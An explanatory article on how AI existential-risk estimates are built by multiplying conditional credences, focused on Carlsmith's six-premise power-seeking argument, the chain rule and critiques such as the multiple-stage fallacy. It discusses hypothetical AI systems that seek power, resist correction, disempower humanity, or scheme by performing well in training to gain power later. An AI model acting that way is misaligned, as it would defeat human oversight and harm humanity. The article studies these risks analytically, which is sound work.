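# Conditional credences and linked premises in estimates of AI existential risk

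## The six-premise argument and how its credences are multiplied

Estimates of existential risk from artificial intelligence give the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, which the philosopher Toby Ord defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Human extinction would count, and so might a permanent loss of control over the future. Nobody can calculate this probability from past cases, because there are none, so the estimates are judgements. Some people estimate the probability of the whole outcome directly, while others split the route to catastrophe into premises, judge how likely each one is if the earlier ones are true, and multiply the probabilities.

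The best-known estimate by multiplication comes from Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out six premises and multiplies his credences in them to reach a risk of about 5 percent by 2070. His worry concerns AI systems that pursue goals of their own and gather power because power helps with almost any goal. A capable system with the wrong goals would work against the people trying to correct it, whereas a crashed plane does no further damage. Critics still start from his version. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) disputes the case for two of the premises and treats his version as a leading formulation of the argument.

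### Credence, conditional credence and the chain rule

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability, such as 70 percent that it will rain tomorrow. An unconditional credence is the probability a person gives a claim without supposing that any other claim is true. A conditional credence is the probability they give it if they suppose that some other claim is true.

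The probability of A given B equals the probability that both are true divided by the probability of B, provided that B has some chance of being true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives the example of a die, which has a 1/3 probability of landing 1 given that it lands odd. Dividing the two probabilities gives the same answer, since the probability of landing 1 (and so odd) is 1/6, the probability of landing odd is 1/2, and 1/6 divided by 1/2 is 1/3.

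Multiplying both sides of the ratio by the probability of B gives the chain rule, the theorem that the probability of several claims together equals the first one's probability times each later one's probability given all before it. For three claims:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

Suppose a traveller has to change trains and wants to know the chance that the first train runs late and she misses her connection. Over 100 such journeys, the first train runs late 30 times, and she misses the connection on 15 of those 30. Her credence in a late train should be 30 percent, and her credence in a missed connection given a late train should be 50 percent. The chain rule gives 30% × 50% = 15%, which matches the 15 journeys in 100 on which both happen.

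She would get the wrong answer if she used her unconditional credence that she will miss the connection. She misses 17 connections in 100 overall, and 30% × 17% is about 5%, a third of the right answer. This product is too low because a late train makes a missed connection far more likely. If lateness had no effect on the connection, the conditional and unconditional credences would be equal, and either would give the right answer. The chain rule holds whether or not the claims are independent, as long as each credence after the first is conditional on all the claims before it.

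### The six premises

Carlsmith's premises concern a particular kind of AI, which he calls an APS system, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". Such a system has three properties:

- It outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military and business strategy.
- It makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of a model of the world.
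- Its model of the world is good enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and things.

AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go, plans in the required sense but has no strategic awareness, because it models only the board. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request does not qualify either, unless it produces the plan in order to advance some objective. Carlsmith deliberately set a low bar for capability, so the definition includes some systems that could not threaten humanity even in large numbers.

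The table puts his premises into plain words, with the credences he gave in April 2021. The last column multiplies them as they come.

| | Premise (by 2070) | Credence, given all earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2 | There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3 | It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
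| 4 | Some deployed APS systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% |
| 5 | This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6 | That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In the report, each premise after the first ends with a vertical bar, the usual mathematical sign for "given", and the numbers of the premises before it. Premise 4 ends with "| (1)–(3)", so the reader should judge it on the supposition that premises 1, 2 and 3 are all true. The 65 percent for premise 4 is therefore Carlsmith's credence that power-seeking AI will do a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, given that the first three premises are true. His credence that all four premises are true is the product of the first four percentages, about 14 percent.

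He writes that the probability of a high-impact failure rises a lot once he conditions on the premises about incentives and the difficulty of alignment, because in such a world people are probably building systems that are both dangerous and tempting to use. Thorstad restates the six premises without the conditional bars, as he notes in a footnote. This suits a paper about whether the claims are well supported, but anyone who multiplied unconditional credences in them would risk the traveller's mistake.

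Carlsmith gives reasons for every number, though some of the reasons are thin. For premise 1 he relied on forecasts available in 2021, including a model by his colleague Ajeya Cotra in which the probability of "transformative" AI by 2070 was above 65 percent. He put 80 percent on incentives because planning and strategic awareness would be useful for running companies or doing long-term research. The remaining 20 percent is mostly the chance that collections of specialised tools do the same work without forming an APS system.

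Premise 3 is the hardest to state, and Carlsmith found it the hardest to judge. It counts a system as safe if the system doesn't seek power in the situations it actually meets, even if it might in other imaginable ones. The premise depends on both how hard safe systems are to build and how easily unsafe ones pass for acceptable, since an obviously dangerous system poses little threat if nobody wants to deploy it. Carlsmith thinks developers who train systems by rewarding good behaviour will struggle to control what those systems aim at. But he also expects ordinary testing to expose many problems, and law, liability and public anger to make reckless deployment less attractive. He gives the premise a credence of 40 percent.

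For premise 4, Carlsmith gives a 35 percent chance of avoiding trillion-dollar damage, mainly because earlier, smaller accidents would put people on their guard and companies have a strong interest in avoiding such costly mistakes. The same considerations lower his credence in premise 5. Damage of a trillion dollars, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, is far short of disempowering everyone, but a world that has let things go so far already seems to him to be in serious trouble. He says he has thought little about premise 6. His 95 percent credence applies to unintended disempowerment, and he leaves open that humanity might one day do well to share power with AI systems deliberately.

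The credences of 40 percent lower the total the most. Because the total is a product, changing any one credence changes the total by the same proportion. For example, raising the credence in premise 5 from 40 to 80 percent, with the others unchanged, would double the total to about 10 percent. Someone certain of premise 1 would get about 8 percent from the other five.

### Other routes and later revisions

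Carlsmith calls the 5 percent a lower bound even on the probability of catastrophe from power-seeking AI before 2070, because the product covers only cases in which all six premises are true. Such a catastrophe could also happen with at least one premise false, which would add to the total probability. For example, he notes that someone might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. Developers might deploy dangerous systems by accident, although nobody found them attractive. AI that falls short of the APS definition might also seek power.

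For all of these he would add "maybe" a percentage point or two, for a total of 6 or 7 percent, and he describes the adjustment as especially unprincipled. It is small because he thinks the premises capture most of his uncertainty. If he learned that one of them was false, he would feel much less worried, at least for the next half-century. The adjusted figure still excludes catastrophes that don't involve AI power-seeking, such as AI that gives dangerous power to the wrong people, and anything after 2070.

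In a talk in March 2022, Carlsmith said that his estimate had risen from 5 percent to somewhere above 10 percent. He had raised premises 2 to 5 in particular but had not settled on new values. If premises 1 and 6 stay the same, raising each of the other four by a little under a fifth (to about 94, 47, 77 and 47 percent) is enough to take the product from 5 to 10 percent. He also described the original estimate as unstable, with low and high inputs moving it between about 1 and 40 percent.

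When he left for the AI company Anthropic in November 2025, Carlsmith wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* (2025) of a "double-digit" probability that the technology such companies are building destroys humanity's future. He gave no date by which this would happen and did not calculate the probability from the six premises, so it is not a new estimate of the product of their credences.

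### Why split the claim

Although the inputs are rough, Carlsmith's main reason for splitting the claim instead of guessing at the total is that it makes disagreement easier to locate. Two people who put the probability of the same catastrophe at 5 percent and 50 percent know only that they disagree until they compare their credences for the six premises. They can then see whether they differ about the pace of AI progress, the difficulty of alignment or the likely response of governments, and argue about that.

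Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, put his own credences into the argument in the Alignment Newsletter before looking at Carlsmith's. He got 3 percent, then decided that he had set premise 4 too low and moved to about 4 percent. He attributed the remaining gap between his estimate and Carlsmith's mainly to his greater optimism about possible remedies, and said it was tiny compared with the uncertainty in both estimates. Thorstad also sorts objections to the argument by premise. Sceptics about the technology reject premise 1, and some philosophers reject premise 6 because they deny that a future without humans would be a catastrophe. Thorstad himself disputes the case for premises 3 and 4.

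The method works less well when the premises are worded loosely. Carlsmith concedes that people who disagree about a premise may be interpreting it differently, since terms such as "strong incentives" and "much harder" are imprecise. He thinks the overall estimate is less ambiguous than the estimates for individual premises.

Listing the premises separately also reveals hidden conjunctions, which are claims that are true only if several other claims all are. Someone asked whether AI will disempower humanity by way of the events in the table may say "30 percent" without noticing that this commits them to at least 30 percent on each premise, since a conjunction is never more probable than any of its parts. They must also hold high conditional credences at nearly every step. If the six were equal, each would have to be about 82 percent. Some people, on seeing this, will lower their total, and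 others will find that they do believe each step that strongly. Carlsmith argues that a direct forecast, or an argument with very few premises, can let people skip this check. He also lists several biases that many-step estimates may introduce, and he tries shorter versions of the argument in an appendix.

Carlsmith does not always multiply credences to reach an estimate. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), he gives about 25 percent to the possibility that an advanced AI performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. He has no quantitative model behind this figure, which he describes as "just pulling a number from my gut". The estimate assumes that training has produced a goal-directed, somewhat better-than-human model that understands its own situation, so an unconditional estimate would also have to include the probability of such a model.

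The reasons for the premises in the six-premise argument overlap. Thorstad points out that the leading arguments for premises 3 and 4 both appeal to the idea that power is useful to agents with almost any goal. Someone who becomes more or less confident in that idea therefore has reason to raise or lower both credences together. The chain rule allows for premises linked in this way, and if every conditional credence is right, so is the product. But the product is a single number, and it doesn't show that the person giving it may be unsure about the idea that links the premises.

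## What it means to suppose that an earlier premise is true

The chain rule gives the right overall probability only if each credence is conditional on all the premises before it. Carlsmith's 65 percent for premise 4 should therefore be the credence he would have in it if he learned only that premises 1 to 3 are true. He could infer more from those premises than they state. For instance, if safe systems turn out to be much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive, then alignment research has probably gone badly and companies' tests are probably missing problems. The 65 percent has to reflect such inferences.

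### Learning a fact and decreeing it

A jar contains beans that are all the same colour, either red, green or blue, with each colour equally likely. Someone draws 100 beans from it. Before the first draw, the credence that any given bean will be blue is 1/3. If the first bean is blue, the rest must be too, so the credence for each later bean, given that the earlier ones were blue, is 1. The chain rule therefore gives 1/3 × 1 × 1 and so on, which is 1/3, for the probability that all 100 are blue. Multiplying the 100 unconditional credences of 1/3 would wrongly give about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸.

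Drawing the first bean changes the later credences only because it is evidence of what is in the jar. If a friend instead paints the first bean blue, its color is no evidence about the other beans, so the credence that the next one is blue stays at 1/3. Conditioning on a premise means treating it as something one has found out about the world, like the color of the drawn bean, and not as something one has made true, like the color of the painted bean.

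Learning that an event happened and decreeing that it happens still give different answers when that event does affect another. In the earlier example, the traveller's first train runs late on 30 journeys in 100, and she misses her connection on 15 of those 30. Snow causes 12 of the 30 delays and also holds up the connecting train, so she misses it only twice. A fault on her first train causes the other 18, and she misses the connection on 13 of them. If she learns that her train is late, her credence in a missed connection should be 50 percent, because snow may have caused the delay.

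Now suppose that a prankster delays her train by pulling the emergency brake on a journey picked at random. Snow falls on only 12 journeys in 100, so the connecting train will probably leave on time. Her chance of missing it is 12% × 2/12 plus 88% × 13/18, or about 66 percent. Her unconditional credence that she will miss it is 17 percent. The chain rule requires her conditional credence that she will miss it given that her train is late, which is 50 percent. If she used 66 percent, she would put the chance that her train is late and she misses the connection at 20 percent, when it is 15 percent.

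Philosophers call the two kinds of supposition indicative and subjunctive, after the grammar of the sentences that express them. Most people accept that if Lee Harvey Oswald didn't shoot President Kennedy, someone else did. Far fewer accept that if Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, someone else would have. People judge the first sentence by holding on to the fact that somebody shot Kennedy, and the second by imagining a different history. The chain rule needs the indicative kind of supposition. *Four Approaches to Supposition*, by Eva, Shear and Fitelson, works out how the two kinds bear on both yes-or-no and numerical judgements, and Gebharter (2026) uses causal models to bring both kinds under one account.

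In 1929 the philosopher Frank Ramsey described how two people who are unsure whether p is true can argue about whether q will happen if it is. They add p hypothetically to what they already know and argue about q on that basis. They don't need a credence in p itself. Alan Hájek's *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be* (2003) makes a related point against defining conditional probability as a ratio. Someone can be sure that a fair coin has a 1/2 probability of landing heads if tossed, while having no credence about whether anyone will toss it, so there is no probability of a toss to divide by. Forecasters also mostly judge the conditional credence directly, and use the ratio, if at all, to check that their judgements are consistent.

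Premise 5 is that power-seeking AI that has already done a trillion dollars of damage will go on to disempower humanity. Its probability depends a good deal on whether one learns that premise 4 is true, meaning that the damage has happened, or merely stipulates it. Stipulating it means adding the damage to the world one expects, where regulators and cautious companies would probably contain a sudden disaster. Learning it should lower one's opinion of the institutions that would have to stop the problem from spreading, because Carlsmith expects a good number of smaller accidents to come first, and the damage would mean that people had failed to respond properly to those warnings. Damage on that scale might also frighten governments into a worldwide ban, which makes premise 5 less likely in both cases.

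On the standard Bayesian account, a person's credence in A after learning B should equal the credence they already had in A given B. Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012), in *Updating*, compared the two in three experiments and found that supposing B moved people's judgement of A less than learning B did. If the same thing happens with a list of premises, people's conditional credences will stay too close to their unconditional ones, and the overall estimate will be too low whenever the premises support one another. The experiments compared supposing and learning a single event, so they don't show how far a six-premise estimate would fall short.

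Some of the gap may be reasonable. In *Supposing and learning*, Bonanno distinguishes receiving reliable information that A is true from reasoning about what would be the case if A were true, and argues that the two differ in important ways. Learning also brings details, whereas a supposition contains only the claim itself. Someone who learns that premise 1 is true learns it from particular systems, built by particular companies in particular ways, and these details can raise or lower the later credences.

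### Silver's six stages

A failure to condition is easier to spot in a forecast about a past American election than in one about 2070, because the election's outcome is known. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of becoming the Republican candidate for president. According to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, Silver listed six stages that Trump had to pass (free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire, winnowing, delegate accumulation and endgame) and gave him at best a 50 percent chance at each. Multiplying six 50 percent chances together gives 1.6 percent.

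By late March 2016, Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's numbers gave him a 50% × 50% = 25% chance of passing the last two. Prediction markets, where people bet on the outcome, put the chance near 75%.

Silver's multiplication is valid only if each 50 percent is conditional on Trump's having passed the earlier stages. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who uses the case to criticize multi-stage estimates in general, doubts that Silver's figures were conditional. He thinks Silver probably pictured the Trump of August 2015 trying to collect delegates the following spring. Silver should have pictured a Trump who had already beaten most of the field, and asked what that would imply about Republican voters.

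*A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking* (Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam 2016) distinguishes two ways in which the stages depended on one another. Whatever helps a candidate win one stage, such as popularity with voters, also helps with the others, and winning a stage gives the candidate momentum. If Trump had been declared the winner in New Hampshire only because someone miscounted the votes, he would still have gained momentum. A real win was also evidence of how popular he was, just as the first blue bean is evidence about the jar. A correct conditional credence includes both effects.

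Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam add that every candidate faced a similar series of hurdles. Applying Silver's reasoning to all 17 original candidates would give each about 2 percent, which adds up to roughly a third, although one of them was almost certain to win. Silver could reply that some of his stages were particular to Trump, but Trump was leading the polls, and even an equal split would have given him 6 percent.

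The market price is not a perfect test of Silver's numbers. By late March, bettors knew that Trump had passed four stages, but they also knew how many delegates he had and who was left to oppose him, and Silver could not have put those details into a supposition in August. A low starting figure was not absurd either, since Trump's success surprised many people. Correcting the combined chance of the last two stages from 25 to 75 percent would have raised the total only to 4.7 percent. The rest of the problem, if there was one, lay in the first four stages, where passing each stage should have made the next one likelier. Trump's nomination was near-inevitable by early February, according to the Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose*. At that point he had yet to finish, or had only just finished, at least three of Silver's stages, and three stages at 50 percent each give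 12.5 percent.

### How much the condition changes Carlsmith's numbers

In the main argument of his report, Carlsmith supposes that there are strong incentives to build and deploy APS systems, and his credence that safe systems will be much harder to build is 40 percent. In an appendix, he shortens the argument to three premises, leaving out the one about incentives. His credence is then 35 percent. He explains in a footnote that the premise about difficulty requires a dangerous system to look attractive enough to deploy, which is less likely without strong incentives.

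A difference of five points looks minor, but the comparison hides a larger one. The 35 percent is an average over worlds with strong incentives, to which he gives 80 percent, and worlds with weak ones, to which he gives 20:

35% = 80% × 40% + 20% × (credence given weak incentives)

The unknown credence is 15 percent, so he thinks premise 3 is more than twice as likely if incentives are strong as if they are weak. Supposing that they are strong adds only five points because he already expected it, so his initial 35 percent included most of the effect. Even if premise 3 were impossible with weak incentives, his credence given strong ones would be 35% / 80%, or about 44 percent, an increase of only about nine points. Conditioning on a premise makes a big difference only when the premise would be surprising, and in his argument the least expected premises are 3 and 5, at 40 percent each.

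If he had mistakenly used 35 percent in the main argument, the total would have been 4.5 percent instead of 5.1. The shorter version also lets us check whether his credences fit together. Its total is 65% × 35% × 20% = 4.55%. But it covers every case that the six premises cover, along with some in which incentives are weak, so its total should be at least 5.1 percent. The gap is small enough to put down to rounding, and he reports both totals as about 5 percent. Still, his probabilities are slightly off, even though he says he tried to make them consistent across the versions.

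Dropping the conditions altogether has a far larger effect. In Thorstad's version, the fifth premise is that "this problem" will grow into the full disempowerment of humanity, and the sixth is that "such disempowerment" will be an existential catastrophe. Read as plain claims about the future, with nothing supposed, the sixth can be true only if the fifth is, and the fifth only if the fourth is. If every premise works like this, Carlsmith's unconditional credences are the running products of his conditional ones: 65, 52, 21, 14, 5.4 and 5.1 percent. The overall estimate is then the last figure, because premise 6 can be true only if all the others are. Multiplying all six would give about 1 in 38,000, since the chance that nobody can build such systems by 2070 would lower the total six times.

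Thorstad doesn't multiply credences, so he doesn't make this mistake, but anyone who wants to turn his objections into credences needs to be careful. He accepts that AI systems will often have slightly wrong goals, but argues that this gives little reason to expect them to seek power to the point of disempowering humanity. As an illustration, he told an older model, GPT-4o, to suppose that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. The model refused on moral grounds.

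A reader who finds GPT-4o's answer reassuring should lower their credence in premise 3. For premise 4, they have to suppose that safe systems have still turned out to be much harder to build, and the answer should then reassure them less. Applying the objection at full strength to both premises would count it twice.

### Premises 1 and 2 in late 2026

Some of what Carlsmith had to suppose in 2021 has begun to happen. If premises 1 and 2 are true, his credences in them become 100%, and his other four credences stay the same because he gave them on the supposition that premises 1 and 2 hold. His overall estimate is then 40% × 65% × 40% × 95% = 9.9%.

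For premise 1 to be true already, some existing systems must have all three APS properties at an affordable price. Planning and affordability are the easiest to grant, since companies sell coding agents that plan a programming job, carry it out and correct their own mistakes. In Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, describes the models as "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities". This is an impression from someone who sells the models, not a measurement, but premise 1 needs it to be true only of some tasks that bring power, such as hacking or scientific research.

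Strategic awareness is the hardest of the three properties to check. A model that can write fluently about politics and business evidently has information about power, but it is unclear how much it uses that information in making its own plans.

The case for premise 2 is stronger. Carlsmith's main doubt was that specialised tools would do the work instead, and he wrote that if the premise is false, systems without the APS properties are "basically the only game in town". That is hard to reconcile with the general-purpose agents already on sale, which plan their own work. Treating both premises as settled is a fair approximation, though strategic awareness is its weakest part.

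The 9.9 percent figure is right only for someone who learns that the two premises come true at some point before 2070. Learning that they came true by 2026 should also change Carlsmith's credences in premises 3 to 5, probably raising them overall. He was hopeful about premise 3 partly because 50 years is a long time to make progress on controlling what systems aim at, and an early arrival removes most of that time. It also leaves another 44 years in which things can go wrong. However, his bar for capability is low, so systems that meet it in 2026 may still be far too weak to disempower anyone.

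Carlsmith could have predicted the rise from 5.1 to 9.9 percent. In 2021 he gave a 52 percent chance that both premises were true, which would nearly double his total, and a 48 percent chance that at least one was false, which would reduce the risk from this argument to zero. The average of the two results, weighted by their probabilities, is 5.1 percent. In a May 2023 essay, he gives a comparison that he credits to the researcher Katja Grace. People in a boat think there is an 80 percent chance of a waterfall ahead and, if there is one, a 10 percent chance that it is big enough to kill them. Their risk of death is 8 percent, but they should expect it to rise to 10 percent when they see no sign marking the river as clear. A rise of this kind is not evidence that the original estimate was wrong.

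His actual estimate rose sooner and further, passing 10 percent by the spring of 2022, months before the release of ChatGPT and years before anyone could call premise 1 settled. That figure still included the chance that no APS systems arrive by 2070. If he kept premise 1 at 65 percent, a total above 10 percent means a risk above 15 percent once such systems are possible, compared with about 8 percent on his 2021 numbers. Both of these risks already assume premise 1, so learning that it is true cannot explain the increase, which came mostly from the higher credences he now gave premises 2 to 5.

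In the 2023 essay, Carlsmith explains that his total of 5 percent, with 65 percent on premise 1, implied that he would be about 92 percent confident of avoiding this kind of catastrophe if such systems arrived. When he imagined facing machines that outdid people at science, strategy and persuasion, he did not expect to feel nearly that safe. He had supposed that premise 1 was true without grasping what that would be like.

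He illustrates the mistake with someone who is 80 percent confident that GPT-6, which did not exist at the time, will be frighteningly capable. If it is, their credence in an AI catastrophe will be 50 percent, and if it isn't, 10 percent, so their credence now should be 80% × 50% + 20% × 10% = 42%. But GPT-6 feels unreal from a distance, so they put the first conditional credence at 20 percent instead of 50, which brings the total to 18 percent. They would now agree that, if GPT-6 proves frighteningly capable, they will sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 if the catastrophe happens, because they expect the ticket to be worth $20 in that case. If GPT-6 does prove that capable, they will value the ticket at $50 and have to sell it for $30.

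This way of checking a conditional credence assumes that the later judgement is the better one, and Carlsmith admits that it may not be. Someone with a fear of flying knows that their estimate of the chance of a crash will shoot up once they are on the plane, but they should not raise it now for that reason. So a conditional credence should be what one would have good reason to believe on learning the premise, which may differ from what one would feel. Carlsmith trusts his later self about AI because he will have much more evidence by then, and he would defer just as readily if his later self were less afraid.

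He also leaves open how far events justified his own revision. By the rules of probability, a person should think there is at most a 50 percent chance that their credence will ever double. His more than doubled soon after the report came out. He writes that enough worrying evidence may have arrived in the meantime, or that the first number may have been wrong.

The "double-digit" probability he gave in November 2025, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, does not settle the question, because it fits both 9.9 percent, rounded to 10, and figures several times higher. Neither that statement nor the 2022 revision included new credences for premises 3 to 6, which would show whether learning that premises 1 and 2 were true had changed them.

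A second forecaster has published more detail. Robins put p(doom), the usual shorthand for a person's best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, at 2.76% in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why* (2025). About a year later, the estimate was more than six times as high, at 17.42%, in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (2026). Robins had changed the probabilities of some of the 11 claims in the argument, which made catastrophe more likely on the whole, but most of the rise came from a change of method. Robins had been scaling down the figure from the separate premises by more than a factor of ten, and had decided that this was a mistake.

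## Does multiplying many conditional credences give totals that are too low?

Yudkowsky calls the pattern he sees in Silver's estimate the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone lists the stages an event supposedly must pass through, gives each a probability, and multiplies them, which makes an ordinary event look very unlikely. Yudkowsky says he has never reasoned this way and advises others not to. He argues that people who do so adjust their credences too little when they suppose that a stage has happened, assign middling probabilities, and forget that an event can happen without passing through every stage on the list.

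Carlsmith knew of this criticism when he published, and his report lists nearly the same problems. He replies in a footnote that a bias in one method does not make another method better, and that some outcomes do require many things to happen first.

### Adjusting too little

Yudkowsky objects that people multiply unconditional credences, and that even those who know to use conditional ones adjust them too little. People find it hard to imagine a surprising event fully enough to revise their beliefs as much as they would after seeing it happen. He does not dispute that the chain rule is exact.

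He used as a bad example a blog post by the programmer Jeff Kaufman about cryonics, the practice of freezing people at death in the hope that later technology can revive them. Kaufman had estimated the probability of each of the many things that could go wrong. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016), Kaufman replies that each estimate was conditional on nothing earlier in the list having gone wrong, as a footnote to the post had explained. For example, his probability that the cryonics organisation would go out of business excluded worlds in which society collapsed, because he had already counted those. He also thought simulating his brain was fairly unlikely to be too expensive, because a world that had got that far would have very cheap computers.

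But Kaufman agrees that it is "really hard" to reason as though one had watched the earlier events happen, and he counts this as a reason to take such predictions less seriously. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post gave an example of the difficulty. Kaufman's figures implied about a 3 percent chance that he would be successfully frozen and kept frozen. If that happened, one explanation would be that cryonics had become a big, successful industry, which would also make it more likely that somebody develops a way to revive people. Kaufman had about 30 probabilities, and few people could adjust each of them for every such explanation.

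Carlsmith may have adjusted too little at premise 5. *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, includes Carlsmith's replies. In one, Carlsmith says he has been thinking about revising his 40 percent, because a trillion dollars of damage and the disempowerment of humanity may go together more closely than that number reflects. In experiments by Zhao, Crupi and colleagues, supposing an event changed people's judgements less than learning of it did, which is further evidence that people adjust too little when they suppose something.

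### Middling numbers

Soares notes that if someone wants to look reasonably uncertain and gives each of n steps a probability of about one half, the total will be about 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the argument is about. Six steps give 1.6 percent and three give 12.5 percent. Carlsmith's 5 percent lies between these figures, close to their geometric mean of 4.4 percent. Soares worries that the probabilities in Carlsmith's report are "mostly an exercise in deploying the multi-stage fallacy".

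That coincidence is weak evidence, because Carlsmith's credences run from 40 to 95 percent and he gives separate reasons for each. Their geometric mean is 61 percent, well above a half. Still, a little caution at each of six steps compounds. If the right credences had a geometric mean of 70 percent and he shaded them down to 61, the right total would be about 12 percent instead of 5.

Yudkowsky thinks that people who have read about overconfidence are especially prone to setting conditional probabilities too low. Trump's odds in the prediction markets in March 2016 imply about 90 percent for one of Silver's last two stages and 80 percent for the other. Yudkowsky says that anyone who had given 90 percent beforehand would have sounded overconfident.

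Soares tested this on himself. He first gave credences of 85, 95 and 95 percent for the three-premise version of the argument in Carlsmith's appendix, which multiply to 77 percent. He guessed that six premises would give him a lower total, then assigned them 85, 100, 90, 95, 95 and 100 percent, which multiply to 69 percent. Because he was certain of the premise about incentives, the two versions describe practically the same catastrophe, so the totals should match. Some of the eight-point gap may be rounding, since he chose the six numbers quickly and to the nearest 5 percent. But the longer list still lowered his total, even though he was watching for the fallacy.

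Random noise in people's judgement could make these totals too low. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) explains several well-known biases as the result of such noise. In its model, people estimate a probability by counting remembered instances, and they misread each one with some small probability d. The average estimate for an event of probability p is then (1 − 2d) × p + d. With d at 10 percent, someone who should say 90 percent will say 82 on average. Multiplying six such estimates gives a total of about 30 percent, when it should be 53.

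The same noise pulls low probabilities up, so that someone who should say 10 percent will say 18. Multiplying six such estimates would give a total about 34 times too high. Estimates pulled towards one half therefore make the total too low only if most of the correct conditional credences are above one half, which Soares believes about AI catastrophe and many sceptics do not. If the correct credence for premise 5 is 1 percent, a forecaster who avoids extreme numbers will overestimate the risk. However, the model deals with events that people remember, and nobody remembers an AI catastrophe.

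Soares's arithmetic can also give a low probability of survival. In the appendix, Carlsmith rewrites his argument as a list of ways to be safe, any one of which would be enough. Someone who gives each of six ways a credence of one half will conclude that safety is 63/64 likely, which is the same as a 1 in 64 chance of catastrophe. Soares gives an example in which several things must all go right for humanity to survive: it has at least 20 years to prepare, the alignment problem turns out to be pretty easy, and the research culture deals with it competently. Credences of 50, 75 and 60 percent give a 22.5 percent chance of survival. Soares doesn't hold these numbers, but they show that the result depends heavily on whether the long list of requirements is for catastrophe or for survival.

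Carlsmith replies that the second list depends on the claim that humanity needs every item on it. Humanity would have some chance of surviving with less than 20 years to prepare, for instance. He also thinks that some claims are conjunctive by nature. A prediction that you will win the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark eats you deserves a tiny probability, and splitting it into steps is the right way to find it. He thinks three premises are close to the minimum for AI risk: advanced AI arrives, aligning it is a real problem, and people fail to solve it.

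His own three-premise version gives about 5 percent, as does the six-premise version. If he had simply pulled his credences towards one half, cutting the premises from six to three should have raised the total considerably. This is weak evidence, though, because he deliberately made the versions agree. He also says he doubts the exercise does much against bias, since he had got used to thinking in terms of the six premises. The 20 percent he gives the last of the three premises looks like a summary of credences he already had, because the last three premises in the long version multiply to about 25 percent, and one would expect a slightly lower figure without the supposition that incentives are strong.

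A better test would use people who had never seen the six premises. Ideally, some would get the short version and others the long one, and comparing the two groups' average estimates would show how much the number of steps matters.

Kaufman's experience suggests that the number of categories can matter. The first version of his cryonics estimate had so many labelled "other" that the chance of failure for unlisted reasons came to 75 percent. He corrected this after a reader pointed it out. Yudkowsky adds that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages. This does not fit Kaufman, who says that he wanted cryonics to work and had decided before building the model what probability would make him sign up.

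### Forgotten routes

Multiplying the stages on a list gives the chance that the event happens by that route, which leaves out any other routes. Yudkowsky does not think this omission did much harm to Silver's forecast, but he says he has often seen the problem elsewhere. Kaufman left other routes out on purpose. For example, a company might revive his frozen body instead of simulating his brain, but he put the chance of this below 0.1 percent because the chemicals used in the freezing are so toxic.

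Carlsmith adds only a percentage point or two for other routes, which he discusses in his exchange with Soares. He says almost any story in which AI disempowers humanity also involves a trillion dollars of damage, so premise 4 excludes very little. The other routes he can think of are cases where the incentives are weak, or where alignment is easy but people get it wrong anyway, and he does not think these account for more than half of the risk. Even if they accounted for half, his total would only double, from 5 to 10 percent.

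But people are bad at noticing what a list leaves out. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published experiments with a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the causes of a failure into branches. Their tree covered reasons a car might fail to start, such as a flat battery or a faulty ignition, and its last branch was for all other problems. People who saw the full tree attributed about 8 percent of failures to the last branch. Another group saw a tree without three of the main branches, whose causes now belonged under "all other problems". Going by the first group's answers, this group should have attributed about 47 percent of failures to that branch, but they put the figure at 14 percent.

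By analogy, someone who has just read six premises will probably give too little weight to catastrophes that don't fit them, and the percentage point or two that Carlsmith adds for such catastrophes may be too low. But critics of the method who estimate the total directly have the same problem. They also have some list of routes in mind, usually a shorter, unwritten one, and are no better placed to notice its gaps.

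### How good are direct estimates?

Even if the method gives totals that are too low, that is a reason to drop it only if the alternative is better. A participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, wrote that its top forecasters used the method "all the time". The participant could not recall anyone thinking it inaccurate. The comment appeared under a Facebook post by Kaufman and is quoted in a comment on Yudkowsky's post. The method makes sense in geopolitics, where people tend to overestimate the chance that an alarming event will lead to something dramatic, and asking how likely each further step is usually brings the estimate down. But the comment is one person's memory, and questions about the next year or so are much easier to learn from than questions about 2070.

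Kaufman points out that companies routinely estimate what share of a website's visitors will buy something by multiplying the shares who pass each step, and he says this works much better than guessing the final share. Companies can measure each share among the people who passed the previous step, so the numbers are conditional without anyone having to suppose that the earlier steps were passed. There are no such data for the premises about AI.

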